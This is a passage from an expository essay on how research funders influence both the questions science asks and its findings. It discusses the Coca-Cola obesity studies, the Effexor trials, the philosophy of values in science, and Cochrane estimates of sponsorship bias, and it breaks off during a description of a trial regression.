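# Does research funding shape only which questions are asked, or also what is found?

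## What it means for funding to shape questions or findings

Companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for most scientific research, and each favors some kinds of research over others. Hardly anyone disputes that funders influence which questions scientists study, but people disagree about whether funders also influence what scientists find. The disagreement matters because most readers of a scientific result rely on it but know little about how it was funded.

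Coca-Cola's spending on obesity research seems to have influenced mainly which questions were asked. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, gathered 389 papers from 2008 to 2016 whose authors acknowledged money from the company or certain of its affiliates. They analyzed the abstracts with a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words they tend to share. Four themes (physical activity, energy balance, diabetes and obesity) accounted for more than half of the papers. "Energy balance" is the idea that weight depends on whether people burn as many calories as they eat, so that enough exercise can offset drinking a lot of soda. The funded author with the most papers had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance at high levels of energy intake.

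The company had a reason for this emphasis. It put $1.5 million into the Global Energy Balance Network, a non-profit. *Coca-Cola responds to criticism over research funding* (Groden, 2015) reports that the network argued that obesity comes primarily from inactivity. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) quotes Coca-Cola's internal proposal for the network, which said its purpose was to "change the conversation" about obesity. This does not make any of the 389 papers wrong, because a study of exercise and body weight can be careful and correct and still leave sugar out.

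In the second case, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, the best-selling drug of its competitor Eli Lilly. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, the economist Oostrom (2024) found that Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. All seventeen trials compared the same two drugs on the same standard outcomes, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug.

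Seventeen trials are too few to settle whether funding affected the results. If funding made no difference, and thirteen of the seventeen were going to favour Effexor anyway, at most one of the three non-Wyeth trials would favour it about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Oostrom uses the pair as an illustration and bases her conclusions on a much larger set of trials. It is still a good illustration, because the trials address the same question under different funders and their findings appear to vary with the funder.

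### The stages of a study and the kinds of funder

Funding can influence a study at six stages. In an antidepressant trial, the *question* might be whether one drug works better than another for adults with major depression. The *researcher* chosen to study it brings habits of method and perhaps a record of past results. The *design* sets the dose, the length of treatment, the kind of patient and the comparison (which may be a placebo, a strong rival drug or a weak one). Decisions about the *data* cover who records them, who keeps them and who else may see them. *Analysis* turns the data into a result. In antidepressant trials, a psychiatrist or psychologist usually scores each patient's symptoms on a rating scale, and analysts then count the patients whose score has fallen by at least half at about eight weeks. *Publication* determines whether people outside the project learn the result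 and how it is described to them.

Research funding takes four main forms. Companies pay for research on their own products or on matters that affect their sales; Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70 per cent of clinical trials. Governments pay through agencies such as the United States National Institute of Mental Health. Philanthropies give grants out of private wealth. Some companies also pay their own staff a salary to do research.

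In practice the kinds of funding overlap. The Coca-Cola Foundation is a philanthropy, but Serôdio and colleagues counted its grants as Coca-Cola money. Oostrom treats a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer paid for the trial, or if an author was affiliated with the company or declared a conflict of interest involving it. By that definition, only 54 of the 509 published trials she studied had no sponsored drug. Government agencies funded 20 of these, 32 listed no government or industry money and had a first author at a university or hospital, and two had support from an unrelated firm.

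Funders other than companies can also have an interest in what research finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of the Soviet biologist Nikolai Vavilov, whom the state sentenced to death because his genetics did not fit its ideology. Governments and universities also have milder preferences, such as for large and striking effects. Oostrom argues that a general preference for large effects would help either drug in a trial equally, whereas Wyeth had an interest only in Effexor. For her purposes, and for most of the evidence on sponsorship, the relevant question is whether the funder gains from one particular answer.

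### Constitutive values, contextual values and the value-free ideal

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino divided the values at work in science into two groups. *Constitutive values*, such as accuracy and consistency with the evidence, follow from the aims of science and set its rules of acceptable practice. Accuracy, for example, requires the people running a trial to report how many patients improved even when the number disappoints them. *Contextual values* are the personal, social, political or commercial values of the setting in which science is done. A funder can bring these into research, as with Coca-Cola's wish to go on selling sugared drinks.

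The wish to save lives that draws somebody into cancer research is also a contextual value. Elliott and Richards use this example in *An Introduction to Values and Science* to point out that such values are often praiseworthy. The term "contextual" describes where a value comes from, not whether it is good.

The *value-free ideal* is the view that contextual values may guide the choice of questions and the use of results, but not the acceptance of conclusions. The name is a little misleading, since the ideal allows constitutive values throughout research and contextual values in much of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides research into four stages, a division that goes back to Max Weber: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis as the answer, and spreading and applying the result. The ideal is meant to keep contextual values out of the second and third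 stages. Almost everyone accepts that funders and society at large influence the first, and little can keep values out of the last.

In a later essay, *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino explains why people have wanted such protection, although she doubts that it can succeed. We want to accept theories impartially, without wishful thinking, and we want results to hold for everybody, whatever their culture or politics. A funder who could buy conclusions would defeat both hopes, because readers with other interests would have no reason to accept them.

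The ideal says what scientists should aim for, not that they can reach it, and critics have disputed both that it is worth aiming for and that it can be reached. Elliott and Richards report that most philosophers working on the subject now regard it as untenable, though several have recently tried to revive some version of it. Part of the case against it is Longino's argument that contextual values can enter through background assumptions, the beliefs that make data count as evidence for a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, whose work did much to discredit the ideal, still denied that a value may serve as evidence, so on her view, as on the older one, Wyeth's revenue is no reason to believe that Effexor works.

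### Agenda effects and finding effects

The ideal separates two kinds of influence, and some notation makes the boundary between them easier to test. Let F be the funder, Q the question a study addresses, and R the result it reports. P(Q | F) is the probability that a study addresses a particular question, given its funder. P(R | Q, F) is the probability of a particular result, given both the question and the funder.

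- An **agenda effect** is a change in which questions scientists study that is due to who pays. It means that P(Q | F) varies with F.
- A **finding effect** is a change in the reported answer to the same question that is due to who pays. It means that P(R | Q, F) varies with F while Q stays fixed.

The value-free ideal tolerates agenda effects and forbids finding effects, at least where the funder's interest is what changes the answer. The Coca-Cola papers suggest an agenda effect and the Effexor trials a finding effect, but neither case quite meets the definition. Serôdio and colleagues modelled the topics of Coca-Cola's papers alone. Establishing an agenda effect would also require data on the topics of obesity research with other funders, since exercise might be popular there too. Both formulas also describe associations, while the definitions require the effect to be *due to* the payer.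 Coca-Cola may have chosen to fund researchers who had always studied exercise and who might have written the same papers on a government grant.

R stands for the *reported* result, so finding effects include more than cheating. A company could run twenty careful trials of its drug and publish only the twelve that came out well. Every published number would be accurate, but the published company-funded trials would favour the drug more often than they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a narrower term from Torsten Wilholt, preference bias, which means breaching a research community's conventional standards in order to arrive at a particular result. Preference bias would produce a finding effect, but a finding effect can also arise when nobody breaches a standard or intends the effect.

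Holding Q fixed is the difficult part of the definition. Oostrom found that companies tend to fund trials of drugs that work better to begin with, and to test them against weaker competitors than other funders choose. Comparing all company trials with all other trials therefore means comparing answers to different questions. To avoid this, she compared only trials of the same pair of drugs. Even those trials can differ. Among the Effexor trials, one enrolled outpatients in Portugal, another enrolled inpatients in France, and another began with a higher dose.

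How narrowly to describe Q is partly a matter of choice, and that choice can determine whether an influence counts as shaping the question or the finding. Suppose a company tests its drug only against a weak rival. If Q is "does this drug beat that rival?", the company has only selected a question, and has answered it correctly. If Q is "is this a good drug for depression?", the choice of rival is part of the study's design and biases the answer. A funder who wanted to deny any effect on findings could always choose the narrower description. It makes sense to describe Q at the level at which readers will use the answer. Doctors want to know what to prescribe, so for them the choice of a weak rival shapes the finding.

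There is a third possibility, in which the overall picture of a field shifts although every single answer in it is unbiased. It follows from the way the two probabilities combine. The chance that a study with funder F reports a given kind of result is a sum over all the questions the study might have asked:

P(R | F) = Σ P(Q | F) × P(R | Q, F)

Suppose researchers study only two questions: whether exercise controls weight and whether sugared drinks add weight. Honest studies produce results that suit a soft-drink company 80 per cent of the time on the first question and 20 per cent of the time on the second, whoever pays. Other funders divide a hundred studies equally between the two questions, and 50 of the results suit the company (40 on exercise and 10 on sugar). The company also funds a hundred studies but puts ninety of them into exercise, and 74 of the results suit it (72 on exercise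 and 2 on sugar). Company-funded studies look more favourable overall, even though the funder makes no difference to the findings on either question. Someone who compared only the totals would mistake the difference for bias in the findings.

The literature as a whole has also changed. It began with 50 studies of each question and now has 140 on exercise and 60 on sugar, and the share of results that suit the company has risen from 50 to 62 per cent. A reader who looked up only the sugar question would still get an unbiased answer, but a journalist or official who asked more generally what science has found about the causes of obesity would come away with a different impression than before.

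The same thing can happen within a single question, where the notation fits less well. Suppose two honest laboratories use different methods, and one tends to get results that an industry welcomes. The industry gives that laboratory a large, unconditional grant. Neither laboratory changes its answer, but the funded one now publishes five papers for every one from the other. The formula counts this as a finding effect, since industry-funded papers on that question tend to favor the industry. Yet the money hasn't changed any individual scientist's findings, and a search for misconduct would find none.

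These problems are hard to deal with in AI safety research, the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Many of the systems it examines are commercial products, and their developers, the companies that build and sell them, often keep the models' internal workings, training data and usage records private. A university that distrusted Wyeth could obtain Effexor and run its own trial, but a researcher who distrusts an AI developer may be able to test only what the developer gives access to.

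## Can the choice of questions be kept apart from the acceptance of answers?

A company can ask a question for purely commercial reasons and still get a correct answer. Wyeth paid for trials of Effexor because it wanted to outsell Eli Lilly's Prozac, but if the trials followed a sound method, shareholders in both companies ought to draw the same conclusion from the data.

In the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers turned this thought into a distinction between the *context of discovery*, where scientists come up with questions and hypotheses, and the *context of justification*, where they test them. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes it as an attempt to lift science above the violent cultural divisions of the period. Under this distinction, a scientist could take a question from a sponsor, a political party or a dream, because the origin of a question is no evidence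 for or against any answer to it.

The separation restricts critics as well as funders. As Longino points out, people who believe in it can criticize a sexist study for failing to be value-free, but they must also accept results they dislike if impartial methods produced them. Likewise, a doctor who believes in it has to find something wrong with an Effexor trial, rather than dismiss it merely because Wyeth paid for it.

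All this works only if data and logic can settle the answer once somebody has fixed the question. Longino denies that they can.

### Longino's argument from background assumptions

Her argument starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. Data are observations, such as the hormone levels and behaviour of some animals. A hypothesis, such as that the hormone causes the behaviour, usually concerns something nobody observed directly. It therefore does not follow logically from the data, and the same data are consistent with several conflicting hypotheses. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*.

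Scientists rely on background assumptions to get from evidence to conclusions. In one of Longino's examples, researchers find that a hormone is correlated with a kind of behaviour. This correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if we assume that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur, but not if we assume that hormone secretions are effects or by-products of those processes.

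Suppose the aggressive males in a colony have twice as much of a hormone as the placid ones. A researcher who thinks of hormones as causes will conclude that the hormone makes males fight, while one who thinks of them as effects will conclude that fighting raises the hormone. Neither has made an error in calculation or method. Measuring another thousand animals in the same way would make the estimate of the ratio more precise, but it wouldn't show which researcher is right.

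Contextual values can enter here, because logic does not require either assumption. Somebody who already believes that men and women are born to different roles may find it obvious that hormones drive behaviour, and a company that sells a hormone treatment would like others to believe it. Careful researchers can still let such values in. They check their measurements and statistics, but they seldom state assumptions of this kind and may not realise that they have made one.

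Longino claims that no procedure can guarantee the removal of social values from scientific judgment. It does not follow that every result contains somebody's politics, or that a funder can get any answer it likes. Researchers can test an assumption once they have noticed it, for example by injecting the hormone into randomly chosen males and seeing whether those males fight more. The new experiment would need assumptions of its own, such as that an injection acts like a natural secretion, but the people who disagreed about the first assumption may well agree about these.

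### Longino's four conditions and commercial funding

Individuals often can't see their own assumptions, so Longino relies on the research community to find them. In her view, a community's conclusions are objective to the extent that it meets four conditions. It has recognised *venues* for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds, which she calls *uptake*. Critics and defenders can appeal to *public standards*, which are themselves open to criticism. Finally, the community has *tempered equality of intellectual authority*, meaning that expertise may give a person's views more weight, but wealth and position should not decide who is heard.

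In *Longino's Theory of Objectivity and Commercialized Research*, Jukola (2015) applies Longino's theory to two prominent cases in biomedicine and finds some features of commercial research alarming. The approval of a group of heart drugs in the United States illustrates how money can affect each condition. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) takes the history of that approval from the philosopher Bennett Holman.

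A heart attack can leave a patient with extra heartbeats, which doctors had linked to sudden death. Several companies had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Together with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, they organised a conference to decide what trials of these drugs should measure. Trials could count deaths, which would take a long time, or extra beats, which was cheaper. But a drop in extra beats would show that a drug helped patients only if suppressing the beats prevented deaths. The experts disagreed about whether it did, but the panel chose to count beats anyway. A later trial, which began in 1987, compared the drugs with a placebo and counted deaths. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

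On Holman's account, the conference was a venue for criticism in name only. Most of the speakers favoured the industry's position. The cardiologist Joel Morganroth, who led the panel and had company support in setting the agenda, several times stopped critical discussion of the assumption when researchers asked for it. Uptake of criticism also failed. Several FDA members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted the measure anyway. The measure then became a public standard, so a study could rely on the disputed assumption and still fully meet the field's rules. The companies undermined equality of authority by increasing their funding of researchers who agreed with them, placing the same study in several leading journals, and hiring friendly researchers to give seminars to the doctors who would prescribe the drugs.

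This is a single case, and philosophers discuss it because it ended so badly. Commercial money can also pay for criticism. Eli Lilly had good reason to look for faults in Wyeth's trials of Effexor, and Longino's conditions don't exclude critics who have something to gain. Competition helps less when the competitors all benefit from the same assumption. The makers of the heart drugs competed for patients, but all of them gained from a cheap way to win approval. Longino warns that an assumption shared by a whole community escapes criticism and may even grow stronger, because it seems to have survived every challenge. Her remedy is to include critics from outside the community, though she admits that none may be available.

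The philosopher Justin Biddle objects that Longino's theory presupposes people who are completely open to criticism, and that such people could criticise their own beliefs without any community. Eigi (2015) replies in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* that even they could not do this without other people. Sponsored research raises a more practical difficulty, because a researcher whose next grant depends on a company is unlikely to be completely open to criticism. More conferences and journals will not then be enough by themselves to increase the uptake of criticism.

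### How much evidence is enough

Researchers who agreed on every background assumption could still disagree about when to accept a conclusion. Richard Rudner made this point in 1953, and Douglas has done much to revive it as the *argument from inductive risk*. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence risks either a *false positive*, accepting a false hypothesis, or a *false negative*, rejecting a true one. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be, which the evidence itself does not determine.

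Take a chemical that may cause cancer. Let p be the probability that it does, given the evidence. Let M be the cost of missing a real carcinogen and A the cost of a false alarm. Calling the chemical safe has an expected cost of p × M, and calling it a carcinogen has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. It is therefore better to call it a carcinogen whenever

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose that a health agency and a chemical's manufacturer each pay scientists to judge the same study of rats. Both groups agree that, before the study, there was a 10 per cent chance that the chemical was a carcinogen, and that the tumour counts are six times as likely if it is one as if it isn't. The study therefore raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40 per cent. The agency thinks a missed carcinogen is four times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold for calling the chemical a carcinogen is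 20 per cent, and its scientists call it one. The manufacturer thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so its threshold is 80 per cent, and its scientists say that nobody has established a danger.

The difference in the standard of proof is larger than it looks from the two percentages. The agency would have been satisfied by results 2.25 times as likely if the substance is a carcinogen as if it is not, whereas the manufacturer would require results 36 times as likely. Yet neither has got the 40 per cent wrong. The funder has made no difference to the reported result if that result is a probability, but if it is "carcinogen" or "no established danger", there is a finding effect, even though nobody tampered with the data.

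Douglas argues that such judgments also go into the data themselves. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Experts have to decide how to classify ambiguous slides, and those who are anxious to avoid a false alarm will count fewer tumours. An industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less dangerous and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The disagreement alone doesn't show which experts read the slides correctly.

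Always choosing the method that is right most often would not avoid the problem. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, illustrates this with the example of giving a rapid HIV test to all 80 million people in Germany, about 40,000 of whom have the virus. The test would detect practically all of them but give false positives to about 240,000 healthy people, so it would be right 99.70 per cent of the time. A fake test that always came out negative would be worthless, yet it would be wrong only about the 40,000 carriers and so right 99.95 per cent of the time. We therefore have to consider false positives and false negatives separately, and most ways of reducing one without collecting more data increase the other.

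Wilholt adds a third consideration he calls *power*, which is how often a method gives a definite result for a given amount of effort. If scientists demanded much stronger statistical evidence before announcing anything, their announcements would be more reliable but far fewer. He concludes that the aim of finding the truth can't by itself determine how to balance the three.

### What is wrong with sponsorship bias?

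If value judgments are a legitimate part of science, the manufacturer appears able to defend itself by saying that it only weighed the errors differently. Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, describes a case in which this defence was available. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association funded several studies of vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics. In one of them, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left deaths from brain cancer out of his estimate of the chemical's effect on mortality. An earlier review had found a link with brain cancer, but Doll argued that nobody had tested it independently. One could call this ordinary scientific caution. Toxicologists later rejected the finding and judged that accepting it had been a scientific failure. A company could use the same defence for the industry studies of bisphenol A that used a strain of rat insensitive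 to oestrogen.

In *Bias and values in scientific research*, Wilholt (2009) set out to explain how preferences can make research deficient even though science is never free of them. His answer was preference bias, the breach of a field's conventions for the sake of a preferred result. In his later paper, he explains that these conventions matter because scientists rely on thousands of results that they can't check. If everyone chose a personal balance between false positives and false negatives, readers would have to guess the values behind each paper before they could interpret it. They don't have to guess if there is a common standard, such as the rule that a result counts as statistically significant only if chance would produce one like it less than 5 per cent of the time. A slightly different threshold might have worked equally well, but a scientist who secretly departs from the agreed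 threshold misleads everyone else.

On this view, the manufacturer's scientists did nothing wrong by having a high threshold. They would do wrong if their field usually called a chemical a carcinogen at a probability of, say, 30 per cent, and they applied their own threshold of 80 per cent without saying so, because readers would take "no established danger" to mean that the probability was below 30 per cent.

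The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger locates the wrong in the claims that researchers make about their evidence. As Leefmann presents his view, evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if it makes H more probable:

P(H | E, K) > P(H | K)

Researchers go wrong when they make false claims about this relation, for example by leaving out data they have. In one of Reutlinger's cases, researchers used the first six months of a study to claim that the arthritis drug Celebrex had fewer side effects than its competitors, although the complete data did not support the claim. In the rat example, the tumour counts raise the probability from 10 to 40 per cent. A scientist who called them "no evidence" of danger would be making a false claim, whatever the scientist thought about the consequences of error, but Reutlinger's account gives no grounds for objecting to "not enough evidence",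 which would not be a false claim.

The heart drugs are a hard case for both accounts. Company researchers who counted extra beats were following the official standard, so they broke no convention of that kind. Leefmann argues that they were also justified, given what the panel had endorsed, in thinking the drugs would help patients. He therefore blames the panel, and he thinks a social account like Wilholt's better explains what it did wrong, because it broke more general rules of scientific discussion, such as the rule that all sides should be heard. Reutlinger could answer that the panel also claimed more than its evidence supported. Leefmann replies that the panel was choosing a standard of proof, which is partly an ethical decision about patients, and that Reutlinger's account can't explain how the companies' interests caused the mistake.

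That last complaint seems to me too demanding. An account of why a claim was unjustified need not also explain why people made it, though in this case both explanations are worth having. The claim that extra heartbeats were a reliable guide to survival overstated the evidence, and Holman's history of the conference explains how that overstatement became official.

Ohnesorge's more serious objection to Wilholt is that a field's conventions may already suit the industry. By one estimate, about 95 per cent of the results of phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in humans, remain unpublished, so a company that keeps its results private breaks no convention. Publishing them would make it easier to detect harmful drugs without making it harder to detect helpful ones, so Ohnesorge thinks we can criticise the convention on purely empirical grounds. He uses the term *structural industry bias* when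 money sustains a poor standard. He compares research conventions to the early choice of a substance for thermometers. Physicists had to pick mercury, air or alcohol without knowing which was best, but they later tested them against each other.

Ohnesorge also takes the phase 1 results as a counterexample to Wilholt's claim that every choice of method involves a trade-off. I doubt they are one, because publishing more trials gives researchers more data, and Wilholt's claim is most plausible when the amount of data stays the same. The main objection, which does not depend on this, is that if "biased" means only "in breach of convention", an industry could avoid the charge of bias by getting its preferences written into the conventions, as the makers of the heart drugs did.

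All these writers assume a line between legitimate and illegitimate influence. In *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, de Melo-Martín (2024) thinks that philosophers have conflated four reasons for drawing one. She accepts two of them, that values may distort results and that scientists may impose their own values, or their funders', on people who had no say. The other two are that values may undermine public trust and that some values are bad, but she argues that neither adds a new reason. Distrust is warranted only where there has been distortion or imposition, and what people call bad values are often just values they disagree about.

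In one of her examples, which involves no company, the United States Fish and Wildlife Service called in 2001 for an end to irrigation from Upper Klamath Lake to protect two endangered fish species. The National Research Council, in an assessment commissioned by the Department of the Interior, found no sound scientific basis for the Service's recommendation on water levels. Unlike the Council, the Service gave priority to the fish. She argues that if both assessments were sound and took proper account of the people affected, the remaining disagreement was between farming and conservation, and calling one side's values illegitimate would not help resolve it. She thinks much of the debate about industry bias is a similar conflict over values, and she recommends being open about values in such conflicts rather than banning some of them.

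Openness would improve the manufacturer's report on the chemical, but the 80 per cent threshold would still be objectionable on her second ground. The people who drink the water suffer most of the harm from a missed carcinogen, and nobody asked them about the threshold.

### The reply from defenders of the ideal

The value-free ideal still has defenders, including Gregor Betz, Robert Hudson and Michał Sikorski. In *Values, Bias and Replicability* (2024), Sikorski argues that anyone who allows non-scientific values into the justification of hypotheses must accept funder bias as legitimate scientific conduct. Wilholt and Reutlinger try to avoid that conclusion, and the amount of work this takes counts in Sikorski's favour.

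Betz offers a way to keep the ideal in practice. In Ohnesorge's summary of his 2013 argument, Betz concedes that flatly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis involves judging how bad it would be to be wrong, but denies that scientists have to do either. They can report how uncertain they are and what their conclusions depend on. In the rat example, both teams would report a 40 per cent probability that the chemical is a carcinogen. The agency and the manufacturer could then apply their own thresholds, in public and under their own names, and the scientists' report would be the same whoever had paid for it. The heart researchers could have written that the drugs suppress extra beats and that they will save lives *if* suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. Doctors would then have known that nobody had shown that it does.

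Douglas gives two reasons why hedging does not remove value judgments. First, scientists often can't work out how uncertain they are. Studies of causes of death, for example, commonly use death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Second, and more fundamentally, "40 per cent" is itself a claim that might be wrong, so a scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

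Betz can answer that this regress does little harm if the hedged claim is vague enough. We might reasonably doubt that the probability is 40 per cent but not that it lies between 10 and 80, and we would accept the wider claim however bad we thought a mistake would be. I think this is a good answer to the charge that hedging is impossible. But very wide ranges are of little use, and they also favour some funders over others. A manufacturer that wants to avoid regulation would be content with a report that the chemical is somewhere between probably harmless and probably dangerous. Choosing how wide to make the range means trading reliability against power, and Wilholt thinks that kind of choice requires a value judgment.

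Betz's own example, the guidance on uncertainty used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has also met difficulties in practice. Ohnesorge reports two criticisms. Katie Steele argues that such scales of confidence are too coarse to convey what the scientists know. Stephen John points out that the panel's fourth report made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice because it left out a study that had not yet gone through peer review. Leaving the study out required a judgment that a premature warning would be worse than no warning.

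Hedging also works only for assumptions that people have noticed. The experts at the heart-drug conference knew that the link between extra beats and death was in dispute, and they could have said so in one sentence. Longino was more concerned with assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, and hedging can't account for those.

### What evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about facts. Researchers counted deaths in a trial to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives, and got an answer for the drugs they tested. They can also compare one convention with another, as physicists did with thermometers. And they can check how well scientists hedge in the way Betz recommends, by collecting past claims that they gave a 40 per cent chance of being true and seeing whether about 40 per cent of them were.

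Researchers could test whether a funder's experts weigh errors differently or simply do worse work by giving the same unlabelled slides, some with known correct readings, to pathologists hired by a manufacturer and to others hired by a health agency. If the manufacturer's pathologists missed more tumours but raised fewer false alarms, they would probably be using a higher threshold for reporting a tumour. If they missed more tumours and raised just as many false alarms, they would be reading the slides less well, and their view of which errors are worse would not excuse that.

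Evidence of this kind would not settle how many false alarms we should accept to avoid missing one carcinogen, or who should decide, because people who agreed about what every slide showed could still disagree about both.

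## How much the results of sponsored studies differ

Medical researchers have compared industry-funded trials with other trials since the mid-1990s. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, they have published hundreds of such comparisons. Medicine suits this work because most trial reports declare who paid, and trials within one area are often similar enough to combine. The comparisons estimate the *sponsorship effect*, the difference in results between studies that an interested party paid for and comparable studies with other funders.

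Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017). The review draws on 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. The search for papers ended in 2015, and Cochrane had published no newer version as of August 2026, so the estimates leave out roughly the last decade of trials.

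### The Cochrane estimates

The review expresses each comparison as a *risk ratio*, which is one probability divided by another:

risk ratio = P(favourable | industry sponsor) / P(favourable | other sponsor)

Industry studies reported favourable results for efficacy, meaning whether the treatment works, 1.27 times as often as independent studies did. If half of the independent studies favoured the product, 63 or 64 out of every hundred industry studies would favour it. If industry studies had been favourable only as often as independent ones, they would have produced about a fifth fewer favourable results, or 100 for every 127.

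| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For efficacy it is narrow and stays well above 1. For harms it runs from a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many, a range so wide that it shows almost nothing about whether the results differ. Cochrane's summary calls the harms results "similar", but "unknown" would be more accurate. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

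Many other studies report *odds ratios*, which make the same difference look larger. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry alone had funded (92 per cent) and in 85 of the 106 that had other funders as well (80 per cent). The risk ratio is only 1.15, but the odds ratio is 2.9.

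An older review by Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), found an odds ratio of 4.05 in favour of the sponsor. This may be much closer to Cochrane's result than it looks, once it is converted to a risk ratio in the same way. If 70 per cent of independent studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 90 per cent of company studies are, which gives a risk ratio of 1.29. If only half of independent studies are favourable, the risk ratio is 1.6.

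### Why the usual checks find nothing wrong

Reviewers normally judge a trial's reliability with a checklist. They ask whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment, and whether patients and doctors were kept from knowing who was taking what (blinding). They also ask how many patients the researchers lost track of before the end, and whether the report omits outcomes they had measured. Cochrane found that industry studies did better than others on blinding and as well on the rest. Lexchin and colleagues reported that none of the thirteen studies that had looked at methods found industry research to be of poorer quality.

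A quality checklist can miss bias in sponsored research because it looks only at how one trial was run. A company can randomise and blind a trial perfectly while testing its drug against a weak rival. It can also run four trials this carefully and publish only the best one, in which readers will find no fault. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* suggested both inappropriate comparison drugs and publication bias as explanations for sponsored studies' favourable results. It also found that company-funded research was less likely to be published.

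Some of the difference also arises when researchers draw conclusions from their results. Cochrane's ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions means that if 90 per cent of independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75 per cent of industry studies would. A later Cochrane review, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen and colleagues, 2019), found a similar gap in systematic reviews, which gather and summarise existing studies of a treatment. Reviews whose authors or funders had financial ties to drug or device companies were about twice as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (a risk ratio of 1.98, based on 411 reviews). But in the one study that compared how often the results themselves were statistically favourable, covering 124 reviews, those with ties were if anything slightly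 less favourable, with a ratio of 0.84 and an interval from 0.62 to 1.14.

Two studies that matched otherwise similar systematic reviews found the same gap in conclusions. The evidence on results is too limited to show that funding doesn't influence them, but it suggests that a reader with little time is better off reading the results of a company-linked review than its conclusions.

### Trials of the same two drugs

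The main objection to reading Cochrane's ratios as bias is that companies tend to fund trials of better drugs. This objection has some force because most of the comparisons behind the ratios mix trials of different treatments. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues warn in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that studies comparing trials by funder often risk *confounding*, in which something associated with industry funding, such as a better drug, produces the difference. They also warn of reporting bias. Researchers who compare trials by funder and find no difference may be less likely to publish their results than those who find one.

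Oostrom addresses the first worry by comparing only trials of the same drugs, as with Effexor and Prozac. For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against placebo that involved its manufacturer, 47 per cent of patients on paroxetine responded and 31 per cent of patients on placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Comparing only the response rates on paroxetine would overstate the effect, because patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials.

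Oostrom made 42 such comparisons among published trials, and the difference favoured the sponsored drug in 31 of them. Some rest on a single trial on one side, so her main estimate pools all 1,215 treatment arms (an arm is a group of patients who get the same treatment) from the 509 published trials in a regression:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + baseline for this drug in this pair + error

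Here "sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker had a stake in the trial and 0 if not. The baseline term gives each set of compared drugs its own starting level, so Effexor against Prozac has a separate level from Effexor against placebo, and β measures only differences between trials that compared the same drugs. The controls are the rating scale and the period in which the trial appeared.

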